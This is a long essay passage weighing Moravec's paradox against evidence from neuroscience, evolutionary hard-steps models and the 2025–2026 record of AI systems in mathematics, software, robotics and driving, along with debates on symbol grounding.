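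The number of neurons in the prefrontal cortex depends on where one draws its boundary. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* includes only the cortex in front of the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, and finds 7.6% of cortical neurons there. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports a count that also includes areas that help prepare movements. By that count, the prefrontal cortex has 85% of the neurons in the frontal lobe, which has 34% of those in the cortex. That is about 29% of cortical neurons. The table uses a total of 16 billion neurons for the cortex.

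| Region | Neurons | Share of the brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | about 69 billion | about 80% |
| Cerebral cortex | about 16 billion | about 19% |
| Prefrontal part of the cortex, narrow definition | about 1.2 billion | about 1.4% |
| Prefrontal part of the cortex, wide definition | about 4.6 billion | about 5% |

The narrow count seems to support the thin-layer view. Zheng and Meister, citing Gabi and colleagues (2016), note that the prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the first visual area alone. It holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and mice, so human evolution may have enlarged the whole cortex without increasing the prefrontal share of its neurons. Surface area seems less favorable to the view. According to *The prefrontal cortex*, the region covers up to 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys.

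But deliberate thought presumably uses more than the prefrontal cortex. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the senses and movement take up about three quarters of the cortical surface in macaques but only about half in humans. The rest is association cortex, which combines information from different sources. The main areas for vision, touch and movement are about the same size in humans and chimpanzees, so most of the extra human cortex must be elsewhere.

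Neuron counts are poor evidence for or against the thin-layer view. Association cortex helps us find words, recognise objects and understand other people, mostly without deliberation, so we can't count half the cortex as tissue for deliberate reasoning. The cerebellum isn't purely for movement either. If thought reuses the brain's machinery for navigation, the same neurons may do both jobs, and then we can't divide the brain into a part that reasons and a part that supports reasoning.

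### A billion years in less than a gigabyte

Moravec also claims in the veneer passage that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience. Zheng and Meister's limits on stored knowledge can be used to check this. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemicals, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The limit for the brain is lower, since much of the genome has nothing to do with it.

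On their account, learning adds surprisingly little information. A person who took in ten bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, which at roughly five bits each could hold more than 50 terabytes. That is about 10,000 times as much as the genome and a lifetime of learning could together supply.

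The lifetime limit is less secure than the genome limit because it relies on a rate measured while people were paying attention to a task. Zheng and Meister reply that the brain seems to learn very little from unattended experience. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, so the edges they saw covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This argument is reasonable for the general statistics of scenes, but it doesn't obviously extend to learning to ride a bicycle or to tell thousands of faces apart. If the body handles far more than ten bits a second when it keeps its balance, it might also learn from practice faster than that.

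The genome limit rules out a literal reading of Moravec's claim. Whatever our ancestors passed on about seeing and moving has to fit into less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for building the rest of the body. Describing every connection in the brain would take about 80,000 times as many bits as the genome contains, so the genome must contain rules for building the brain rather than a full description of it. The retina, for instance, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, repeated across the whole field of view, so a change to one gene can alter the wiring in thousands of places. Development and learning have to supply the rest of the detail, so each child builds part of their unconscious competence anew.

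But a short set of instructions can be very hard to find. The combination of a six-digit lock contains only about 20 bits, yet a thief may have to try a million combinations. Evolution may have needed a billion years to find less than a gigabyte of instructions for seeing and moving. The genetic change that made reasoning possible could likewise have been tiny but extremely improbable.

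## Whether late evolution means low difficulty

Brooks's timetable invites an argument from dates to difficulty:

1. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, and only a few million on whatever is distinctively human.
2. The time evolution spent on an ability measures how difficult it was to evolve.
3. So deliberate reasoning, which is distinctively human, was easy.

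Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is roughly 1% of the 550 million years or so that vertebrates have existed. On this argument, reasoning took about 1% of the work. Some astrobiologists make the same kind of argument about life on other planets. Inference's *a lonely universe* states the rule for the origin of life as "The more rapidly on earth, the more probable elsewhere."

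The 1% figure is crude. If reasoning is only 100,000 years old, as Moravec suggested in 1988, its share falls to 0.02%. The last 6 million years also produced upright walking and nimbler hands, and the earlier 544 million also produced kidneys, immune systems and much else that has little to do with seeing or moving. Still, nobody doubts that the distinctively human part came late and fast, so the weak point of the argument is its second premise.

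### The same mutation at two speeds

Suppose an ability needs one particular letter of DNA to change into another particular letter, and this happens in one copy out of 250 million per generation, about the human rate. A population of 10,000 breeding adults has 20,000 copies of each gene, so the change occurs about once in 12,500 generations. Most new mutations soon die out by chance, even useful ones. If carriers have 1% more offspring, the mutation has about a 2% chance of spreading, so the wait is 12,500 ÷ 0.02 = 625,000 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is about 16 million years. In a population of 100 million insects that breed once a year, the same change would occur nearly every year and take hold within about 60 years.

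The mutation is equally hard to make in both populations, but the wait for it depends on the number of animals, how quickly they breed and how much the change helps them. Correcting for population size and breeding speed favours the thin-layer view. Our ancestors were few and bred slowly, so 6 million years gave them far fewer chances of a useful mutation than the same period gives most animals. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before farming at fewer than ten million, compared with about 10¹⁹ insects alive today.

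A bigger problem for the argument is that even an easy change will not spread if its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that cleverer animals may mature more slowly, and that learning is less useful to an animal that is likely to die young. Better planning may also be of little use to an animal without hands, a long life or companions worth learning from. Reasoning might therefore have evolved late because few earlier animals would have benefited from it.

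*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth have done without general intelligence, and that the growth of brains over the past 60 million years is a trend among certain mammals, not in evolution as a whole. The age of a lineage is an odd measure of a trait's value, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring now. But the examples show that most animals get by well without reasoning, so its absence is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve.

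### Why we were bound to find intelligence here

A second difficulty would remain even if we knew all the population sizes and costs. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. In the other, human-level intelligence requires such extraordinary luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, everybody who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it developed. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. It applies to everything our existence required, including nerve cells and complex cells, so it can hide good luck in the early steps of our evolution as well as in the recent ones.

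The conclusion we should draw from our own existence depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about observers. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main candidates for this rule with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 for heads.
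- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many observers. That makes tails 100 times likelier before you learn your room number. The number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

Under the first rule, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, because all evolved observers find the same. The second rule strongly favours easy evolution, because there would be vastly more observers if intelligence were easy to evolve. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely would end up thinking easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. But the second rule does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because most civilisations would then arise early, and few would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

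The second rule has a serious drawback. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who follows it and assigns any probability above zero to the world containing infinitely many observers like us has to be certain that it does. Most people would rather let evidence from biology affect a conclusion about biology. The first rule allows that, as long as our existence did not guarantee the evidence.

### Clever animals on other branches

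Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had not become clever. If a trait evolved separately in several lineages (convergent evolution), it was probably not very hard to evolve from where those lineages started. The worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. All these lineages came to include animals that learn, remember well and use tools. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

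Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the stretch from simple nervous systems to animals like these was probably not exceedingly hard, but they acknowledge that some difficulty might still be hidden. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which they say evolved only once, and it may have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. A crow's intelligence might also work in a way that evolution cannot extend much further, just as a chess program cannot be extended to other tasks.

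This evidence makes the foundations look easier than Moravec supposed. It does not cover human reasoning, which is known to have evolved only once. If anything, it makes the lack of a second case more puzzling, because several lineages had promising starting points and only one developed science.

### How long a hard step takes

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to learn from the dates themselves. He assumed that the path to intelligent observers included a few hard steps, which most planets never complete in time. On the few planets that do, the timing of the steps follows a surprising pattern.

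Robin Hanson illustrates this with five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. In a typical success, the sorted times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We could guess which two times belong to the easy locks, but the other three are nearly equal, even though one of those locks is a hundred times as hard as another. This is because anyone who spent longer on a hard lock ran out of time.

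To derive the general result, suppose that a step has a constant chance λ per year of happening once it becomes possible. The probability density for a wait of *t* years is λe^(−λ*t*). For a very hard step, λ*t* stays close to zero throughout the habitable period, so the density is almost exactly λ whether the wait is a million years or four billion. The density for a history of *n* waits is then λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, which is the same for every set of waits that fits into the available time *T*. The difficulties therefore determine how few planets complete all the steps, but they cancel out among the planets that do, so every set of waits that fits is equally likely.

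With two steps, the sets that fit form a triangle of area *T*²/2, and with *n* steps they fill a volume of *T*ⁿ/*n*!. Now require one particular wait to be longer than *s*. If we subtract *s* from that wait, the remaining waits can be any set that fits into *T* − *s*, which gives a volume of (*T* − *s*)ⁿ/*n*!. Dividing the second volume by the first gives the chance that the wait exceeds *s*:

(1 − *s*/*T*)ⁿ

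The average wait for each step is *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard the step, and the average time left over at the end is the same. According to *New Hard Steps Results*, the mathematician David Aldous extended the equal-waits result to branching paths, so it does not require a single route to intelligence. Cancer researchers have used the same model since the 1950s. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and that the timing of cancers fits the model's predictions.

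For the Earth, let *T* be 5 billion years and *n* be five. A hard step would then take about 830 million years on average, and the chance that a given one takes 6 million years or less is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)⁵, or about 0.6%. The exact inputs matter little. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) allows 1.5 billion years for slow changes in the environment and finds that only two or three hard steps fit. With three steps and 4.2 billion usable years, the chance is about 0.4%.

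A long wait before an evolutionary step is a poor measure of its difficulty, but a very short wait is decent evidence that the step was not hard. If reasoning became possible only with the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, the last stage of its evolution was probably not a separate hard step, which gives the thin-layer view some support.

### When the clock started

That "if" matters because the relevant wait begins when a step becomes possible, which may be long before the lineage that eventually takes it splits off. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the human step as an unlikely one. With the same *T* and *n* as before, the chance of a wait of 500 million years or less is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so such a wait would not be surprising. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for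 evolution?* (2007) likewise counts our own arrival as the last of six hard steps, with the fifth being the appearance of the first large animals about 600 million years ago.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer only that there was at most one hard step in the last 6 million years. Two in such a short time would be a remarkable coincidence, but a single hard step could have been possible for a long time before it happened in an African ape. We can't use the model to choose between the two starting dates, because the choice depends on whether reasoning could have evolved from something like a crow or an early mammal, or needed an animal that already had an ape's hands, brain and social life.

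It also assumes that evolution gets repeated chances at a steady rate. Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately, with no second attempt. For example, a population might settle permanently into one way of life when another would have led to language. Such a step could be extremely improbable and still take almost no time, so a short wait would not be evidence that it was probable. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add catastrophes that can undo a step already taken. Long delays between steps then become less likely among planets that succeed, because a long delay leaves more time for a catastrophe.

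### A history without hard steps

There may have been no hard steps. Carter inferred them from the coincidence that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the planet stays habitable, though biology and the ageing of the Sun have little to do with each other. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are several possible geological reasons.

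Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. They estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live anywhere long term, and that open fires need about 88%. The air did not reliably reach such levels until 420 to 400 million years ago, so it has suited us for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, each major transition came fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

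They also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. All eight of the published lists they compare count *Homo sapiens* as a hard step, largely because there is only one such species. But other species may have made the same transition and died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the structures plants use for photosynthesis, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had independently done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of this amoeba are known, and if they had died out early, we would probably never have known about them. The first species to make a transition may also prevent others from making it. Humans might have done this by taking over the niche for clever toolmakers, and perhaps by driving the Neanderthals to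 extinction.

Neanderthals are a poor second case, however, since they were our close relatives and probably inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor we shared. Competition from humans cannot explain why no such species appeared before humans existed. Oxygen cannot explain the whole delay either. It accounts for the absence of people 600 million years ago, but the air was then suitable for about 400 million years in which, as far as we know, no species made fire. Mills and colleagues could reply that forests, mammals and primates had to come first. That is plausible, but it makes biology the explanation for the last stretch, and the role of biology was the original point of disagreement.

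Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that each transition might have waited for a suitable environment. He objects that the timing would then be a coincidence, because the major transitions are spaced roughly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time the Earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, since some researchers, including Watson, use it to choose which transitions count as candidates. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used a statistical model to estimate that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps enormously. But they started from deliberately vague assumptions about those times, and dates from one planet where intelligent life did evolve can do little to rule out very long ones.

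Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the model, not to have refuted it. Watson suggests looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. It should be rare if photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, so finding plenty of it would be strong evidence against his scenario. It would still not tell us whether the step from ape to human was hard, since a planet can have air like ours without having life that reasons as humans do.

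### A larger primate brain

More direct evidence about that step comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who argued in 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent with a brain the size of ours would have only about 12 billion neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size across species, and their number rises roughly in proportion to the brain's weight. A typical primate brain enlarged to human size should therefore have close to our 86 billion. This suggests that our ancestors needed no new kind of brain, and that much of what made ours possible was already present in the first primates.

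Neuron counts don't show how neurons are connected, though, and a change in wiring could matter a great deal without changing the total. The total alone is also a poor guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Crows have small brains with very densely packed neurons.

Geneticists have found some of the changes that made the human cortex larger. One gene, ARHGAP11B, arose when part of an older gene was duplicated after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2015 that in mouse embryos it makes the cells that produce neurons multiply, and sometimes makes the normally smooth cortex fold. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues found that it also enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses. The gene's new effect depends on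 a change to a single letter of DNA. By the rough calculation above, a small population might wait some 16 million years for one particular change of that kind, which is a long time but far less than a hard step would take. The real wait may have been much shorter, because many different mutations could have enlarged the cortex.

This is fairly good evidence that growing a bigger brain was easy once apes existed, but weaker evidence that reasoning was easy. Nobody has shown that a marmoset with a larger cortex would see what a nest and a doghouse have in common. Penn and colleagues would expect the marmoset to need new machinery for roles and relations, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes that symbolic language was one of life's two major bottlenecks, alongside the genetic code. Neanderthals also had ARHGAP11B and brains as large as ours.

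Genes may explain less than they seem to about why only one lineage developed science. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has done science for only a few hundred, and no known change in the brain explains why it began so late. Science also needed writing, instruments and large numbers of people who could build on one another's results. An animal could be excellent at solving problems and still never develop science. Most octopuses, for example, live for only a year or two, and the mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young have to work out for themselves whatever their mothers learned.

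## The order in which machines acquired human abilities

As far as we know, evolution produced human reasoning only once, but engineers have since given machines many human abilities, and we know when. If deliberate reasoning is a thin layer, machines should have acquired it early, while perception, movement and common sense should have taken much longer. In 1998, Moravec wrote that machines had reached chess and theorem proving, and he expected them to master the hardest abilities, including locomotion and social interaction, within another half century. His forecast fits the record well until about 2012, and less well since.

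### From proofs to prose

The Logic Theorist proved theorems in 1956, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. At that time, no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in an ordinary photograph. Image recognition improved suddenly in 2012. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed it about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015, the best programs made fewer mistakes than a person who had practised the task.

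Go came after vision, which is the wrong order for the thin-layer view if Go is a game of reasoning. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good rule for scoring an unfinished position. AlphaGo therefore combined search with neural networks that had learned, from human games and from playing against itself, which moves looked promising and who was ahead. Moravec could say that Go took longer than chess because it depends more on recognition. That seems fair, but it means that reasoning tasks have no single place in the order, and that we can't tell how much recognition a task needs by calling it a reasoning task.

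Fluent language was a bigger surprise. By the early 2020s, language models could write essays and answer everyday questions, such as why people carry umbrellas, although no robot could tidy an ordinary house. The models skipped the lizard, mouse and monkey stages of Moravec's plan. They learned verbal common sense from text, although Moravec had expected reasoning programs to lack it.

### Mathematics without a body

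Research mathematics came next. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth a million dollars. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote its full results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

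The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If it is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion (there are about 37.6 billion) can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed. The attempt raised the known minimum share of these zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier work by mathematicians.

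A full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog, certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

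Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In a statement quoted by Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

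These results give some support to Moravec's claim that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult", since machines reached the top level of mathematics before they could reliably load a dishwasher. They fit less well with his claim, in the same paragraph, that reasoning is effective only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it, since Claude can reason but has never had a body.

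He could explain Deep Blue's success as a huge search replacing a deeper process, but that explanation is harder to apply here. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who remarked that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so Claude and Alpöge had to connect ideas that people had developed for other purposes. Search surely helped, but blindly trying steps would not have completed 17 million lines.

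### Long tasks and vague ones

Machines have made a similar advance in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these results in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

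Models do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

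Models also struggle with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model estimated from benchmarks to handle 33-hour tasks might therefore manage only one-hour tasks in OpenAI's internal work.

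### Dishes, towels and taxis

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested reasoning and movement in the same machines. Language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

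The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

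Moravec's paradox seems to only partly explain why a machine can do the sum but can't put a shirt in a drum, because the successful tasks also required movement, and Moravec had placed locomotion among the abilities hardest for machines. The models seem to have trouble with gripping, especially when an object is slippery or changes shape. They also had very little practice. It would help to know how well a person could control the same robot by writing code, since even someone who has loaded dishwashers for years might drop a few plates that way.

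Robots with more relevant training do better. The company Figure had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the count as 237 out of 420.

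Figure scored its robots strictly, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To tidy a living room, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Under the same rules, most adults would succeed nearly every time in a stranger's house, but these robots failed almost half the time.

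Driving is further along. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Its cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they can still misread a situation. In December 2025, one drove through the scene of a police stop in Los Angeles.

Most drivers would have immediately understood that they should keep away. The Waymo car evidently had excellent perception and control by the usual measures, but it misjudged what other people were doing. This case fits poorly with any simple ordering in which machines master reasoning before movement, since here the car could drive well but lacked common sense.

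### Was there ever a paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2026 that Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. His essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. The outcome depends on the sample, and Narayanan thinks AI researchers consider only the tasks that interest them. His examples fall into four groups:

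| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses, measuring how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices or hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both humans and machines every day and don't find them remarkable. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they expect no progress. That leaves tasks that are easy only for humans, such as football, which we know is possible because people play it, and tasks that are easy only for machines, such as web search, which is useful.

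Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Difficulty for people then doesn't predict difficulty for machines, because half of the tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and half are hard. But if we ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox would seem to hold without exception, even though the full set of tasks showed no relationship.

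This is a good argument against using the paradox as a general rule, but it doesn't explain why seeing and walking were hard for machines. They could have turned out to be as easy as noughts and crosses, and many researchers in the 1960s expected something like that. Moravec was trying to explain why abilities that people share with other animals had proved so difficult, and this would still need explaining if researchers had catalogued every task.

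The paradox has now been partly tested, at least for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the machines too, although difficulty barely changed among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Among software tasks, the relationship is therefore the opposite of the paradox. The robot tests suggest that the paradox still holds between different kinds of task, such as adding on an abacus and loading laundry. Nobody has yet tested machines on a fair sample of both kinds, for instance by recording everything that a few hundred people do in a day and trying machines on all of it.

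Narayanan also objects that the paradox could not predict progress in vision. Vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until deep learning made it much better around 2012. He notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but lacked graphics chips fast enough to use them. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly, so it is a mistake to assume that manual jobs are safe for decades.

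This holds up well as a warning about forecasts, but it does little to weaken Moravec's own explanation. His 1998 essay argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and that perception lagged because it needs so much computation. He would have expected roughly this kind of breakthrough, one that had to wait for faster chips.

The critique's last objection is that machines reason well only in closed domains. Narayanan argues that reasoning in open domains depends on common sense, which is itself supposed to be hard for machines. He wrote that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

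Ten months later, that is no longer true of mathematics. Lean can check every step of a proof, but its rules don't determine which of fifty years' worth of ideas to combine. It is therefore hard to defend him by calling mathematics a closed domain, and before 2026 few people would have used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a narrow problem.

He also offered a better explanation. Progress may depend on having a verifier, which is a quick and accurate way to tell good answers from bad ones. A machine can play millions of chess games and see who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which were sound. The explanation fits the evidence from 2026 well, since models did best at proofs and at programs with checkable answers, and worse at designing tests, judging philosophy and doing office work.

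Verifiers can't be the whole explanation, though. People also lack a quick and accurate check on philosophical arguments, yet METR found that people judged these arguments better than the models did. Narayanan suggests that the same factors limit human and machine reasoning. If so, people must either learn more from the little feedback they get or start with something the models lack.

### Filling the pool from the surface

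Moravec doubted that anyone could build a machine that began with abstract abilities and acquired perception and movement later. Language models test that doubt. They started with words, then learned to interpret pictures, and can now make a simulated robot walk across a room and play a tune on the piano. Machines can evidently acquire abilities in this order, though language models are still weak at physical chores such as laundry.

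One explanation is that reasoning doesn't require the lower layers, and people rely on them only because those layers evolved first. Another is that the lower layers are necessary, but a machine can get their results from text. People who wrote about cups, rain and jealousy had experienced them, so on this account a language model's competence comes from text that depended on its writers having bodies.

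Philosophers and computer scientists discuss a closely related question under the name of symbol grounding, which is about how a word comes to mean something beyond other words. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent agent needs this connection but does not need a body. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, not Arvind.) They define intelligence as having four properties, and consider whether each needs grounding or a body:

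- Motivation requires the agent to rank some situations as better than others. Symbols alone cannot supply a ranking, so it has to come from something outside them, but that could be a goal in a digital environment.
- Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models learn to predict text from its statistics.
- Understanding causes requires the agent to act and observe what changes. It can do this anywhere with consistent rules, including inside a computer.
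- Learning from experience requires feedback on which outcomes were good and a way to improve. Programs that mastered chess and Go had both.

One proposed example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It could sell code fixes, see which products earn the most, and ask a cooperative human to handle the bank transfers and identity checks. Customers' decisions to pay or not would connect its words to something real.

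Lean arguably does the same for mathematics. It accepts or rejects a proof regardless of the model's own assessment, so a model that works with Lean gets consistent feedback from outside its own text. If that counts as grounding, the 2026 proofs are much better evidence for Ma and Narayanan's view than the imaginary online trader.

But their conclusion depends heavily on the definition. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Moravec would say that this leaves out most of what a mind does. Their trader also needs a person to do whatever it can't. And they expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* in machines with bodies, because digital worlds are so hard to make rich and consistent. That now looks doubtful, at least for mathematics.

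Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take the opposite view of what language models have achieved. They compare how people and models get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can read and interpret what others have written, and can also go and look. A model turns a prompt into a string of words using patterns in its training text, and a person then has to interpret those words. The model has no step that corresponds to looking. They conclude that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded, such as the statement that snow is white, which originally came from people who had seen snow.

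They also precisely define a hallucination, a model's confident invention. For a given question, let *H* be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and let *M* be the set of claims in the model's answer. The model is sound if *M* is a subset of *H*, and otherwise it hallucinates. This definition works well for the colour of snow. It is less clear how it applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because no actual person could have drawn the proof from the literature before November 2026. We could say that an ideal person could have, but if that person can work out everything that follows from the literature, *H* sets almost no limit on what a model might discover.

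Floridi and colleagues seem right about where models got their everyday knowledge, and Ma and Narayanan seem right that finding new knowledge doesn't require a body, at least when something like Lean can correct the mistakes. But the lower layers may still have been needed, because Claude learned its mathematics from people who had bodies, many of whom presumably pictured curves and surfaces as they worked. To show that a machine could do without what it learned from them, somebody would have to train one on axioms alone, as AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, and see whether it invented interesting mathematics.

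The idea that text contains the results of unconscious competence also leads to a prediction. People can write down what they notice and decide, such as that plates go in the lower rack, but not how they adjust their grip on a wet plate, because they don't know how they do it. A machine that learned from text should therefore know a great deal about dishwashers and be bad at loading one, which is what Artificial Analysis found.

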